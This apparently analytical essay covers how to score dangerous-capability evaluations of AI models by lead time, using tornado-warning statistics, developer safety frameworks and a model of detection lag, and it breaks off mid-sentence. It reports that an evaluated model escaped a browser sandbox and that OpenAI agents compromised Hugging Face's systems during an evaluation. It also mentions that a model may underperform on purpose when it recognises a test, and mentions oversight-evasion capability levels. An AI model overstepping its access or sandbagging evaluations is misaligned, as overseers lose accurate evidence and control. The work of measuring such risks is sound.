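# Scoring dangerous capability evaluations by how early they warn

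## Why evaluations are expected to warn in advance

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help a person make a biological weapon or break into a defended computer network. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, run sets of these tests (evaluation suites) on their new models and interpret the results together. The results help developers decide whether the tested model needs stronger protections before public release. Developers also treat them as a sign of what the next model will be able to do. Protections can take months to build, so a company that waits until a model is dangerous to start building them may not have them ready in time.

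OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Nobody can test for such an outcome directly, so evaluations measure abilities that would contribute to one.

### An example from biology and one from cyber security

OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Specialists write test questions across these stages, including some on troubleshooting laboratory work. Other tests check whether the model can operate relevant tools itself, for instance to order precursor materials online. A high score on the questions means that the model can supply sensitive knowledge, but it only partly shows whether a person with little training could then make a weapon.

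Cyber security allows more direct tests, because a model can attack working software. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports tests from August 2026 of Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that its training data included material from the benchmark, so they built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this set, Astra ran code of its own choosing on the target far more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tried it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. On the operating system, it started from an account with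 no privileges and gained full control.

### From a score to a decision

A score is not a reason to act until someone has set a danger threshold, the level of capability at which a developer or a government calls for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind calls this a "Critical Capability Level". OpenAI sets two thresholds in each field, High and Critical.

In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. In cyber security, a model reaches High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of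 attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach High, and during development as well for those that reach Critical.

Deciding whether a score means that a model has reached a danger threshold takes a good deal of judgment. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, and a score above one means the model may have reached the danger threshold. The results go to a group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide that the model has crossed the danger threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a deeper study with outside experts or laboratory trials. Senior management then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation.

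OpenAI also regards any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to elicit its abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, explains that some tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but passing them does not show that it has. The company adds that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic (2026) reported the same difficulty on its page of policy updates in February 2026, writing that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The published crossing date against which a warning is measured may therefore be the date when a developer stopped being confident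 that its model had not crossed.

### Detecting a capability and forecasting one

Better testing can confirm or refute the claim that an existing model has a dangerous capability. The claim that a coming model will have it is a forecast about a system that may not have been trained yet. Such a forecast means little without a date, and it can turn out wrong even if the developer ran every test perfectly.

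The same test can be used both to detect a capability and to forecast it. Suppose a model completes four of the ten steps in a simulated break-in. The test has not detected the capability, but the result can still inform a forecast, provided the developer has some idea how quickly scores have been rising and whether the remaining steps are harder than the first four. Google DeepMind had begun work on such forecasts by 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) cites the company's research on estimating how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, as well as predictions of future capabilities that the researchers had collected from expert forecasters.

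Forecasts are useful because safeguards take time. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of testing it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused all internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) listed some of the consequences: a two-week stop in one kind of training, a hold on the largest planned training run, and "great cost and delays" to research. The new monitoring alone used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

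Late notice explains only part of that cost. OpenAI was also responding to a separate incident, in which its agents had compromised Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. Astra's protections also took longer than four weeks to build, since the company had been adding to its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, when it first released a model that it treated as High. Still, much of the August work was moving research jobs one by one into more secure environments, and with longer notice a developer could do at least some of this while training continued.

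In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for its next tier of safeguards and reported that its teams were already building them, although its models had not yet reached the thresholds that would require them. The plans included access controls, automated filters on what users ask and what the model answers, slower and more detailed monitoring, and a rapid response to newly found ways around the filters.

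### What developers promise

Google DeepMind made the most explicit promise of advance warning. In 2024, Dragan and colleagues announced "early warning evaluations" that would alert the company when a model was approaching a critical level. The company would run them "frequently enough that we have notice before that threshold is reached".

The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published that April, sets out a more detailed procedure. For each Critical Capability Level (CCL), the company defines a lower alert threshold that should "flag when a CCL may be reached" before the next full assessment. The gap between the two levels is a "safety buffer", and if progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold. The section "Detection lag and alert thresholds" discusses how often to test and how wide to make the gap. When a model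 reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response. If they judge that the level is still distant and the risk acceptable, the response may be to update the alert threshold. This is a sensible way to handle false alarms, but it also lets the company move the threshold after a model has reached it.

The April 2026 revision also introduced tracked capability levels, which sit below the critical levels and mark the point at which a model could contribute to significant but not severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out and use the details of its own setting. Cyber attack and harmful manipulation have no tracked level so far. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier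 Safety Framework*, a post they updated for the revision, that the purpose is to "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner".

Reaching an alert threshold triggers an inquiry into how close the critical level is, whereas reaching a tracked level means that a lesser danger is already present and needs proportionate safeguards. In a field with both tracked and critical levels, reaching the tracked level also suggests that the critical one is nearer. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but objects that the scheme still rests on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

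OpenAI commits mainly to detection, aiming for tests that give "high precision and high recall indications" of whether a model *has* reached a threshold. It also commits to starting work on safeguards, without waiting for a formal finding, if a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold. It does not define "likely" or say how early this work should start. One threshold is explicitly a warning of the next. When a model reaches the High level for speeding up AI research, OpenAI expects to have already made significant progress on the large investments in safety and security that the Critical level will require. The framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise it, and in late September, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices for training.

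Anthropic has moved away from promising advance warning. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic could keep that promise only if it could tell when the next level was approaching, so the policy included a fixed safety margin in computing power. Anthropic dropped the margin in October 2024 because it could not say with confidence how large it should be. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), pairs capability thresholds with recommended safeguards and commits the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that discusses whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. The company concedes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide this. It does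 say that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible for automated research, which would amount to an alert threshold in that field.

None of the three companies commits itself to a number of weeks or months.

### Counting warnings and events

Judging these warnings requires a record of what the developer said and what happened next. Weather services keep such records in a table with two rows and two columns. For evaluations, the event being forecast is a crossing, which is the moment a model first reaches the danger threshold, whether or not anyone notices. A warning followed by a crossing is a hit, and a crossing without a warning is a miss. A warning with no crossing after it is a false alarm, and a case with neither is a correct silence.

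The counts below are invented. They describe 100 occasions when a developer looked at its test results and either did or did not warn that a model would cross a certain threshold within a set period.

| | Crossing | No crossing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 hits | 12 false alarms | 20 |
| No warning | 2 misses | 78 correct silences | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Four figures follow from these counts.

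- The base rate, *o*, is the share of cases in which the event happened: 10 of 100, or 10 percent.
- The hit rate, *H*, is the share of events that had a warning: 8 of 10, or 80 percent.
- The false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of non-events that had a warning: 12 of 90, or about 13 percent.
- The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no event followed: 12 of 20, or 60 percent.

People often confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio, which are 13 and 60 percent in this example. A manager who hears "13 percent false alarms" may expect nearly every warning to come true, but here most do not. The ratio depends heavily on the base rate. If the hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same but crossings happen in 55 cases out of 100, there will be 44 hits and 6 false alarms, and the false alarm ratio falls to 12 percent. OpenAI's "recall" is the hit rate, and its "precision"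 is one minus the false alarm ratio, so the original example has 80 percent recall and 40 percent precision.

Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is 86 percent in the original table. A developer who never warned would score 90 percent but miss every crossing.

Real counts are much harder to get because crossings are rare. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cyber security. A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. OpenAI plans to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and if a forecast led it to stop sooner, the crossing might never happen. Someone scoring from the table alone would then count a useful warning as a false alarm.

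The table also doesn't show how early each warning came. Suppose two evaluation suites both have the counts above, and so the same hit rate of 80 percent and accuracy of 86 percent, but one suite's hits all came a month before the crossing and the other's all came a year before. If a developer needs six months to build safeguards, a year's notice is more than enough, while a month's notice leaves five months in which either the model is dangerous and the safeguards are unfinished, or work has to stop. In practice, two such suites are unlikely to have identical counts, because a warning a year ahead has to rely on weaker signs, some of which will mislead. How much credit should the earlier warning get, and how many extra false alarms and misses would cancel it out?

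## What lead time is and how it is measured

Lead time is the time from a warning to the event it warns of. If a developer warns on March 1 that a model will cross a danger threshold, and one does on June 1, the lead time is three months. A warning on the day of the crossing has a lead time of zero, and a warning a month later has a lead time of minus one month. If there was no warning, the lead time is undefined rather than zero.

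Lead times are hard to average over many events. The US National Weather Service has records of its tornado warnings going back to 1986 and has used two official rules for averaging their lead times since then. Under either rule, the average can rise even if no warning comes earlier. AI developers have no comparable record yet, so tornado warnings are a good example of how much a lead-time score depends on its definition.

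### How the Weather Service averages lead times

*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) sorts US tornadoes from 1986 to 2016 by whether forecasters issued a warning before the tornado formed, issued one only once it was on the ground, or never issued one. The table compares the official rules in force until October 2007 with the definition above.

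| | Counted as a hit? | Lead time under the older official rule | Lead time as defined above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned before | Yes | Minutes from warning to touchdown | The same |
| Warned during | Yes | 0 | Negative |
| Never warned | No | 0 | None |

Counting late warnings as hits can inflate the hit rate. Brooks and Correia imagine a system that never warns before a tornado forms but identifies every tornado afterwards. Its official hit rate would be 100 percent, even though nobody would have had any notice. An evaluation suite that reliably found dangerous abilities, but only in finished models, would get the same score.

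Brotzge and Erickson (2008), in *NWS tornado warnings with zero or negative lead times*, found that slightly more than 10 percent of tornado warnings from 2000 to 2004 came as the tornado formed or some minutes later. More isolated tornadoes were less likely to get an advance warning.

The zeros in the older rule also tie the average lead time to the hit rate. Suppose that there are *N* tornadoes, that *N*₁ of them had a warning in advance, and that the mean lead time of those *N*₁ is *L*₁. Every other tornado adds zero to the total, so the mean over all tornadoes is (*N*₁ × *L*₁) / *N*. In words:

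mean lead time = share warned in advance × mean lead time among those warned in advance

Brooks and Correia found no significant trend in the second factor from 1986 to 2011, when it averaged 18.8 minutes. The first factor rose from 26 percent to 70 percent. Multiplying the two gives approximate values for the older official average.

| | Share warned in advance | Mean lead among those (minutes) | Mean lead over all tornadoes (minutes) |
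|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.26 | 18.8 | 4.9 |
| 2011 | 0.70 | 18.8 | 13.2 |
| 2012–16 | 0.53 | 15.6 | 8.3 |

The eight-minute increase in the last column between 1986 and 2011 came entirely from tornadoes that would previously have had no advance warning. Warnings came no earlier, which a reader could not tell from that column alone. The improvement was large, but it did not help a hospital that needs 25 minutes to move its patients.

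The same confusion could arise with evaluations. Suppose one suite warns of eight in ten crossings three months ahead, and another warns of two in ten a year ahead. If misses count as zero, both have a mean lead time of 2.4 months. But a developer that needs six months to build safeguards would never get enough notice from the first suite, and would get it from the second in two cases out of ten.

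If the mean leaves out the zeros, it can rise when a suite gives fewer warnings. Suppose a suite gave warnings 12, 12, 1 and 1 months ahead of four crossings, for a mean of 6.5 months. If the developer had given no warning in the two cases with short notice, the mean among warned crossings would have been 12 months. Reports should therefore give both the share of crossings warned of in advance and the mean lead time among them. When there are only a handful of crossings, listing the individual lead times is better still.

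### The break in 2012

In 2012 the Weather Service's lead time, hit rate and false alarm ratio all fell. The share of tornadoes with an advance warning dropped from 70 percent in 2011 to about 63 percent in 2012 and then to around half. For tornadoes with an advance warning, the mean lead time from 2012 to 2016 was 15.6 minutes, about three minutes shorter than before. The share of tornadoes that got a warning only while on the ground rose to 12 percent.

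Brooks and Correia think the main reason is that forecasters began to require more evidence before issuing a warning. This would fit with the calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one in Joplin, Missouri. A forecaster who waits for stronger evidence raises fewer false alarms, misses more tornadoes and gives the remaining warnings later. Forecasters' ability to tell dangerous storms from harmless ones appears not to have changed. Severe thunderstorm warnings, for which there was no similar pressure to cut false alarms, hardly changed in 2012.

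In Brooks and Correia's model, at the performance levels of 2008 to 2011, lowering the false alarm ratio for tornado warnings by one percentage point would lower the hit rate by about two points. The exact figure depends on how often forecasters considered a warning and rightly decided against it, which the records do not contain, so Brooks and Correia assumed that a tornado occurred in one in ten of the cases in which forecasters considered a warning.

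The default length of a warning also fell from 45 minutes to 30. This limits lead time directly, since a warning that expires after 30 minutes cannot give 40 minutes of lead time.

A developer that raised its alert threshold to avoid false alarms should likewise expect shorter lead times and more misses, even if its tests were as good as before. Anyone comparing lead times across years or companies needs to know the alert threshold in each case.

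### Credit for late warnings

The official rule since October 2007 divides each tornado into one-minute segments. Each segment's lead time is counted from the warning, and a segment without a warning counts as zero. The tornado's lead time is the average over its segments.

*Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the Commerce Department's inspector general, works through a tornado in the Dallas area in December 2022. The tornado lasted 16 minutes, and the warning came seven minutes after it touched down, so the lead time was minus seven minutes. The older rule gives zero, and the current rule gives 2.65 minutes. The current rule averages lead time over one-minute segments and counts both the first and the last minute, so there are 17 segments. The seven before the warning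 count as zero. The other ten have lead times from 0 to 9 minutes, which add up to 45, and 45 divided by 17 is 2.65.

A late warning can thus have a positive official lead time. Tornadoes that last longer also raise the average. If the warning came before the tornado, each extra minute on the ground adds 30 seconds, even though the forecasters did nothing more. Bewley and colleagues found that the current method gives figures 12 percent higher than the older method, which the department's public website continued to describe.

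Even with this more generous rule, the Weather Service has missed its lead-time goal of 13 minutes since fiscal year 2011. It has also missed its goal of a 72 percent hit rate. It met its goal of a false alarm ratio of at most 71 percent in nine of the last 12 years the evaluation covers. The service did meet the lead-time goal for the most destructive tornadoes, about 44 a year out of some 1,400, but the overall average hides this. For the same reason, a developer should not average the lead times of its warnings for a High threshold with those for a Critical one.

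Segment averaging would work especially badly for AI. A tornado ends within minutes or hours, but a dangerous model can stay in use for years, and each additional month would raise the average lead time of a warning that came too late. Keeping lead time negative for late warnings avoids this. It also distinguishes a developer that noticed a crossing after a week from one that noticed after a year, whereas the older rule gives both zero.

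### What counts as a warning

A tornado warning has an issue time, an area and an expiry time, but statements about AI often have no expiry. Suppose a developer said in January 2024 that models "may soon" help novices build biological weapons, and never withdrew the statement. If a model crossed that threshold in June 2026, the statement would have a lead time of 29 months, even though the developer could have said the same about every danger it could think of. A warning that will be scored should therefore name the threshold, the developer or developers whose models it covers, and the period in which the crossing is expected.

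Developers also revise their warnings. Suppose a company warns in February, withdraws the warning in May and warns again in August, and the crossing happens in November. People who relied on the company would have stopped preparing in May, so the fair lead time is three months, counted from August. In general, lead time should run from the earliest warning still in force at the crossing.

Under Google DeepMind's procedure, lead time could be measured from the day a model reaches the alert threshold or from the day staff conclude that the critical level is close. The first date is right for scoring the tests, and the second for scoring the company. If staff wrongly dismiss an alert, it still counts as a hit for the tests but as a miss for the company.

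The third date is when people outside the company learn of the warning, because governments, hospitals and software maintainers can't prepare before then. If a developer publishes a finding four months after reaching it, these groups have four months less lead time than the developer.

### What counts as the event

Lead time can be positive or negative depending on which event the warning is compared with. OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and confirmed that rating on September 1. The announcement came 25 days before the confirmation, but after Astra first had the ability, because the model already existed and OpenAI had been testing it for several days. Counting to the confirmation mostly measures how long OpenAI took to decide on the rating. The correct event here is the moment when Astra first had the ability, because a model can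 cross a threshold without anyone noticing.

Measured lead time also depends on how the threshold is worded. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found many unknown software flaws, two security companies tested whether other models could do the same. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave small, openly available models the relevant passages of code and reported that they recovered much of the same analysis. Several also reported a flaw in code that programmers had already repaired. Fort says that recognising a flaw in an isolated passage is different from finding it unaided in a large program. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that five other models failed to find two of the flaws without extremely revealing hints. Both companies sell security tools and have an interest in the answer, but their results are compatible. The small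 models had already crossed the threshold "can recognise a serious flaw", but the tests give no evidence that they had crossed "can find one unaided".

Which model counts depends on who is preparing. A developer guarding its own systems cares about its first internal model to cross the threshold, which may be months older than the first one it releases. Someone worried about unsupervised attackers cares about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared open-weight and closed models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5, which had come out a little less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older. So for people preparing for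 attackers who use open-weight models, a closed model crossing the threshold is itself a warning, with several months of lead time.

### Months, releases or computing power

Months are the obvious unit for lead time because building safeguards, hiring staff and repairing software all take calendar time. But models do not improve by a fixed amount each month. AISI tracks the "time horizon" of models on cyber tasks, which is the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with about eight months in its November 2025 estimate. An alert threshold set one doubling below the danger threshold would give about eight months' notice at the slower rate and less than five at the faster one.

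Counting lead time in model releases is convenient for developers, who usually make decisions one model at a time, but the intervals between releases are uneven. Among the OpenAI models listed in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the gap between consecutive releases ranges from less than a month to four months. A single new model can also pass both the alert and danger thresholds, which makes the lead time zero releases. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes this case as having no warning period and argues that nobody can guarantee that the milder ability will appear first.

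The third candidate is the computing power used in training. A developer can control it, which is why Anthropic once expressed its safety margin that way. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared computing power with release date as a basis for predicting benchmark scores. They fitted each method to older models and checked its predictions for newer ones, using 38 models. When they predicted scores directly, computing power did slightly better, with a typical error of 11.9 percentage points compared with 12.5 for release date. When they first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score, release date did better. Its typical error was 8.2 points with one such measure and 9.5 with another, compared with 10.5 and 19.7 for computing power. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the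 comparison is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

Pimpale and colleagues used release dates in their forecasts partly because developers no longer publish training compute for most leading models. Without those figures, outsiders cannot measure lead time in compute. Months are the best unit for the score, and a developer can also record releases and compute to help explain why the notice was long or short.

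### Dating a crossing

The date of a warning is usually on record, but the date of a crossing is much harder to establish. A test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded 5 percent of the time on tasks that involved exploiting a common type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With it, the model succeeded 71 percent of the time on a single attempt and 100 percent with several attempts. If the danger threshold had been 50 percent, the first test would have shown no crossing, even though the model was well past the threshold when given the right tools.

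Sometimes a model needs only a larger budget to solve a task it had failed. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that a model may use on a task. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An average attempt at the higher cap cost around $10, which would not deter many attackers.

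AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models had a time horizon on cyber tasks of roughly two hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and roughly 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. This sevenfold difference is about 2.8 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, evaluators who kept to the lower cap would record a crossing of a 14-hour threshold about 13 months late, which could eliminate the year's notice a company believed it had given.

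This error can grow as models improve if the test's budget cap stays fixed. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks more reliably. The effect varies by field. AISI saw continuing gains in cyber security, software and mathematics, where a model can check its own work, but on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

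METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in earlier work cited by *Frontier Lag* (2026) that on some tasks, how evaluators drew out a model's abilities mattered more than which version of the model they tested. Forecasts also depend on how abilities are drawn out. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted when models would solve 90 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. They predicted March 2026 with the best available scaffolding and January 2028 with simple, standard scaffolding.

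A revised test can also move a crossing to a later date. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models again (METR 2026). METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and from 5.4 to 3.5. The revision would move GPT-5 from below to above a three-hour threshold, and both versions of GPT-4 from above to below a five-minute threshold. Most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error, so ordinary uncertainty accounts for much of this movement.

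When later work shows that an older model could do more than anyone thought, the new crossing date should depend on what the original test lacked. If it lacked only a large enough token budget, the crossing should be dated to when the model became available, because anyone with access could have paid for more tokens. If success required a technique that did not exist yet, the crossing should be dated to when the technique appeared, because the model crossed only in combination with it. That date is uncertain, since an attacker may have invented the technique earlier in private.

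A range of dates for when the threshold was crossed is more honest than a single date. Suppose a developer warns in January, a model released in April fails the test, and its successor passes in September. The lead time appears to be eight months. A year later, researchers find that the April model would have passed with better scaffolding, which they had first published in July. The crossing then falls between April and July, and the lead time is between three and six months. The developer should also keep the original figure on record, because it believed it had eight months' notice when it planned its safeguards.

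### Warnings that change the outcome

Acting on a warning can remove the evidence that it was right. Suppose a test suite indicates that a developer's next model could help novices make a biological weapon. The developer adds filters and access controls, releases the model, and no attack follows. If lead time is measured from the warning to an attack, the warning looks like a false alarm, and the tests score worse when the safeguards they prompted work better.

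Tornado verification mostly avoids this problem because it checks whether a tornado occurred, and no warning can stop a tornado. Bewley and colleagues recommended that the Weather Service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), also develop measures based on deaths and economic losses. NOAA agreed only in part, replying that fewer than 1.5 percent of tornadoes kill anyone and half of those kill one person, so a measure based on deaths would rest on very few events. Deaths also depend on things outside forecasters' control, such as whether people have a shelter. Most economic losses are damage to buildings, which a warning cannot prevent.

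These objections are stronger for AI. Severe harm in OpenAI's sense is so rare that there would be almost no cases to base a score on, and whether it happened would depend on the attackers and the police as well as on the model.

Scoring against the capability avoids most of this. Filters and access controls restrict what users can get from a model but don't remove the underlying ability, and evaluators can test a version without them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators may also have access to models without safety training. If the unprotected version passes the danger threshold, the warning was correct, even if the protected version does little or no harm.

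The method fails when the warning prevents the capability itself. A developer may respond to a warning by cancelling a training run or leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and then no model crosses the threshold. Counting the warning as a false alarm would penalize the developer for acting on its own tests, but it can't be counted as a hit either, because nobody knows whether the model would otherwise have crossed. The case should be treated as unresolved, like thresholds that no model has reached by the time of scoring.

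A pause in training distorts the figures less visibly. Suppose a company warns in January of a crossing that would come in July, but then stops training for three months. The crossing comes in October instead, so the lead time is nine months rather than six. The company does have three more months to prepare, but they come from the pause and not from an earlier warning. A scorer can subtract pauses if their lengths are recorded.

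When a company halts a training run after a warning, another developer's model can sometimes provide indirect evidence about whether the warning was sound. If a competitor trains a similar model that crosses the same threshold three months later, the warning was probably sound. The comparison is loose because companies use different data and methods, but it is better than relying on the first company's own account. A developer that could excuse any false alarm by saying it had prevented the crossing would never have a false alarm on its record. To have a warning exempted from counting as a false alarm, a developer should have to show that it stopped or changed a particular training run, and that it recorded the warning before doing so.

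## Detection lag and alert thresholds

Detection lag is the time between a model reaching a capability level and tests showing that it has. A test can show a dangerous ability only in a model that already has it, and may miss it even then. A developer that tests only for the danger threshold will therefore learn of a crossing when it happens or later. Such testing is common. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers 12 developers, most policies use test results to determine whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

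A developer can get advance notice only by setting a lower alert threshold. How much notice it gets depends on how sensitive the tests are, how often the developer runs them and how fast its models improve.

### A mathematical model of imperfect tests

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, worked out what happens when imperfect tests track a rising danger. They used illustrative numbers rather than fitting them to real evaluations.

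One approach places danger on a single scale, *y*. This suits one field at a time, such as cyber attack, where tests run from easy to hard. An AI model's true level at time *t* is *y*ₜ, which nobody can observe directly. Evaluators have tests all along the scale, and the model fails any test above its true level.

Test sensitivity, *r*(*y*), is the rate, per unit of the scale, at which tests near level *y* show that an AI model has reached that level, given that it has. Tests covering a tenth of a unit have an 18 percent chance of showing the ability if the sensitivity is 2, and a 5 percent chance if it is 0.5.

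The evaluators' estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level at which the AI model passes a test. If a model passes tests at levels 2, 3 and 4.5 and fails all the others, the estimate is 4.5, even if it fails a test at level 4.

For the estimate to be no higher than *ŷ*, every test between *ŷ* and the true level must fail. To find the chance of that, divide the interval into thin slices of width *du*. The tests in the slice at level *u* all fail with probability 1 − *r*(*u*)*du*. Multiplying these probabilities together and letting the slices shrink gives

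F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to yₜ

where F(ŷ) is the probability that the estimate is ŷ or lower, and exp(−*x*) means *e* to the power −*x*. If sensitivity is a constant *k*, the integral is just *k* times the distance from ŷ to the true level. Except near the bottom of the scale, the estimate is then on average 1/*k* below the truth, which is half a unit for a sensitivity of 2 and two units for a sensitivity of 0.5.

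Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the test results are independent, but real tests often share a weakness, such as the small token budgets that kept AISI's evaluators from seeing some cyber abilities. If there is a 20 percent chance that a shared weakness hides an ability from every test, the developer will miss at least 20 percent of threshold crossings, however many tests it adds.

### Missed and late crossings

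Call the danger threshold *T*. The tests detect a crossing once the estimate reaches *T*, so the chance that they have still missed it is the chance that every test between *T* and the true level has failed:

chance of a miss so far = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from T to yₜ

Bova and colleagues assume that an unchanged test gives the same result on each later AI model. A test that misses an ability once will therefore keep missing it, and only tests for newly reached levels add information. This assumption is realistic if the test missed the ability because of bad design, but pessimistic if the miss was bad luck.

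Now suppose that danger rises by one unit per time step and sensitivity is a constant *k*. In each step the tests have the same chance of revealing a crossing they have missed so far. On a scale with no upper end, the mean lag would be 1/*k* steps. On a scale that stops at a distance *D* above the threshold, some crossings never come to light, and the mean lag among those that do is

mean lag = 1/k − D × exp(−kD) / (1 − exp(−kD))

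In Bova and colleagues' main example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. Their text gives results for a stronger and a weaker suite but not the suites' sensitivities. The table uses values of 2 and 0.5, which reproduce those results. The last row shows the stronger suite with its strengths reversed.

| Sensitivity up to level 6 | Sensitivity above level 6 | Crossings never detected | Mean lag of detected crossings (steps) |
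|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Under 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.03% | 1.40 |

When evaluators lack good tests for dangers above level 6, the share of crossings that the weaker suite misses rises from 8 percent to 41 percent, but its mean lag falls from 1.55 steps to 1.27. The mean falls because the lost tests would have caught crossings late, and the average excludes those crossings now that they are missed. As with lead times, the mean is misleading without the share of missed crossings.

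Detection also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Bova and colleagues find that both suites miss more than 80 percent of crossings when the threshold is well above level 6, where the suites have few useful tests. At level 8, for example, both miss 82 percent.

### Tests near the frontier and tests of severe dangers

Evaluators with limited money and staff have to decide which levels to write tests for. Bova and colleagues simulated this choice and found that pursuing a single goal can backfire.

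One approach is to write tests only for dangers close to the estimated level of current AI models. Because the estimate tends to be too low, the new tests also target levels that are too low, and the gap between the estimated and actual danger grows with each round. Evaluators who extrapolate from past estimates will also be slow to notice if danger starts to rise faster.

Another approach is to write tests only around the danger threshold. These tests detect a crossing well, but evaluators learn little from them until AI models reach the threshold. If models keep failing the tests, the results can look reassuring, and the developer or government may cut the testing budget just when it should be preparing.

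Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed budget between the two. They add that evaluators who start late have to build more tests in less time and with less knowledge of the trend. These findings depend on simulated budgets, but the formula supports the main point. With an alert threshold at level 3, the reversed suite in the last row of the table has only an 18 percent chance of giving a warning before the crossing at level 5, compared with 98 percent for the stronger suite. Tests of dangers above the threshold can catch a crossing that other tests missed, but they cannot warn of one in advance.

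Sensitivity may also fall just as it starts to matter. In another simulation, competition leads companies to spend progressively less on new tests. The early tests track danger well at first, but AI models outgrow them, and a large gap opens between measured and actual danger just past the danger threshold. An AI model that recognises a test may also underperform on purpose, which lowers sensitivity at the higher levels. A suite's good record on mild abilities is therefore weak evidence that it will detect severe ones.

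### How far below to set the alert threshold

Bova and colleagues calculate how late a test at the danger threshold will be. The same formula gives the notice from an alert threshold set a distance *g* below it. Danger again rises one unit per step, so an AI model that reaches the alert threshold will cross the danger threshold *g* steps later. The warning comes in time if any test in between shows the ability:

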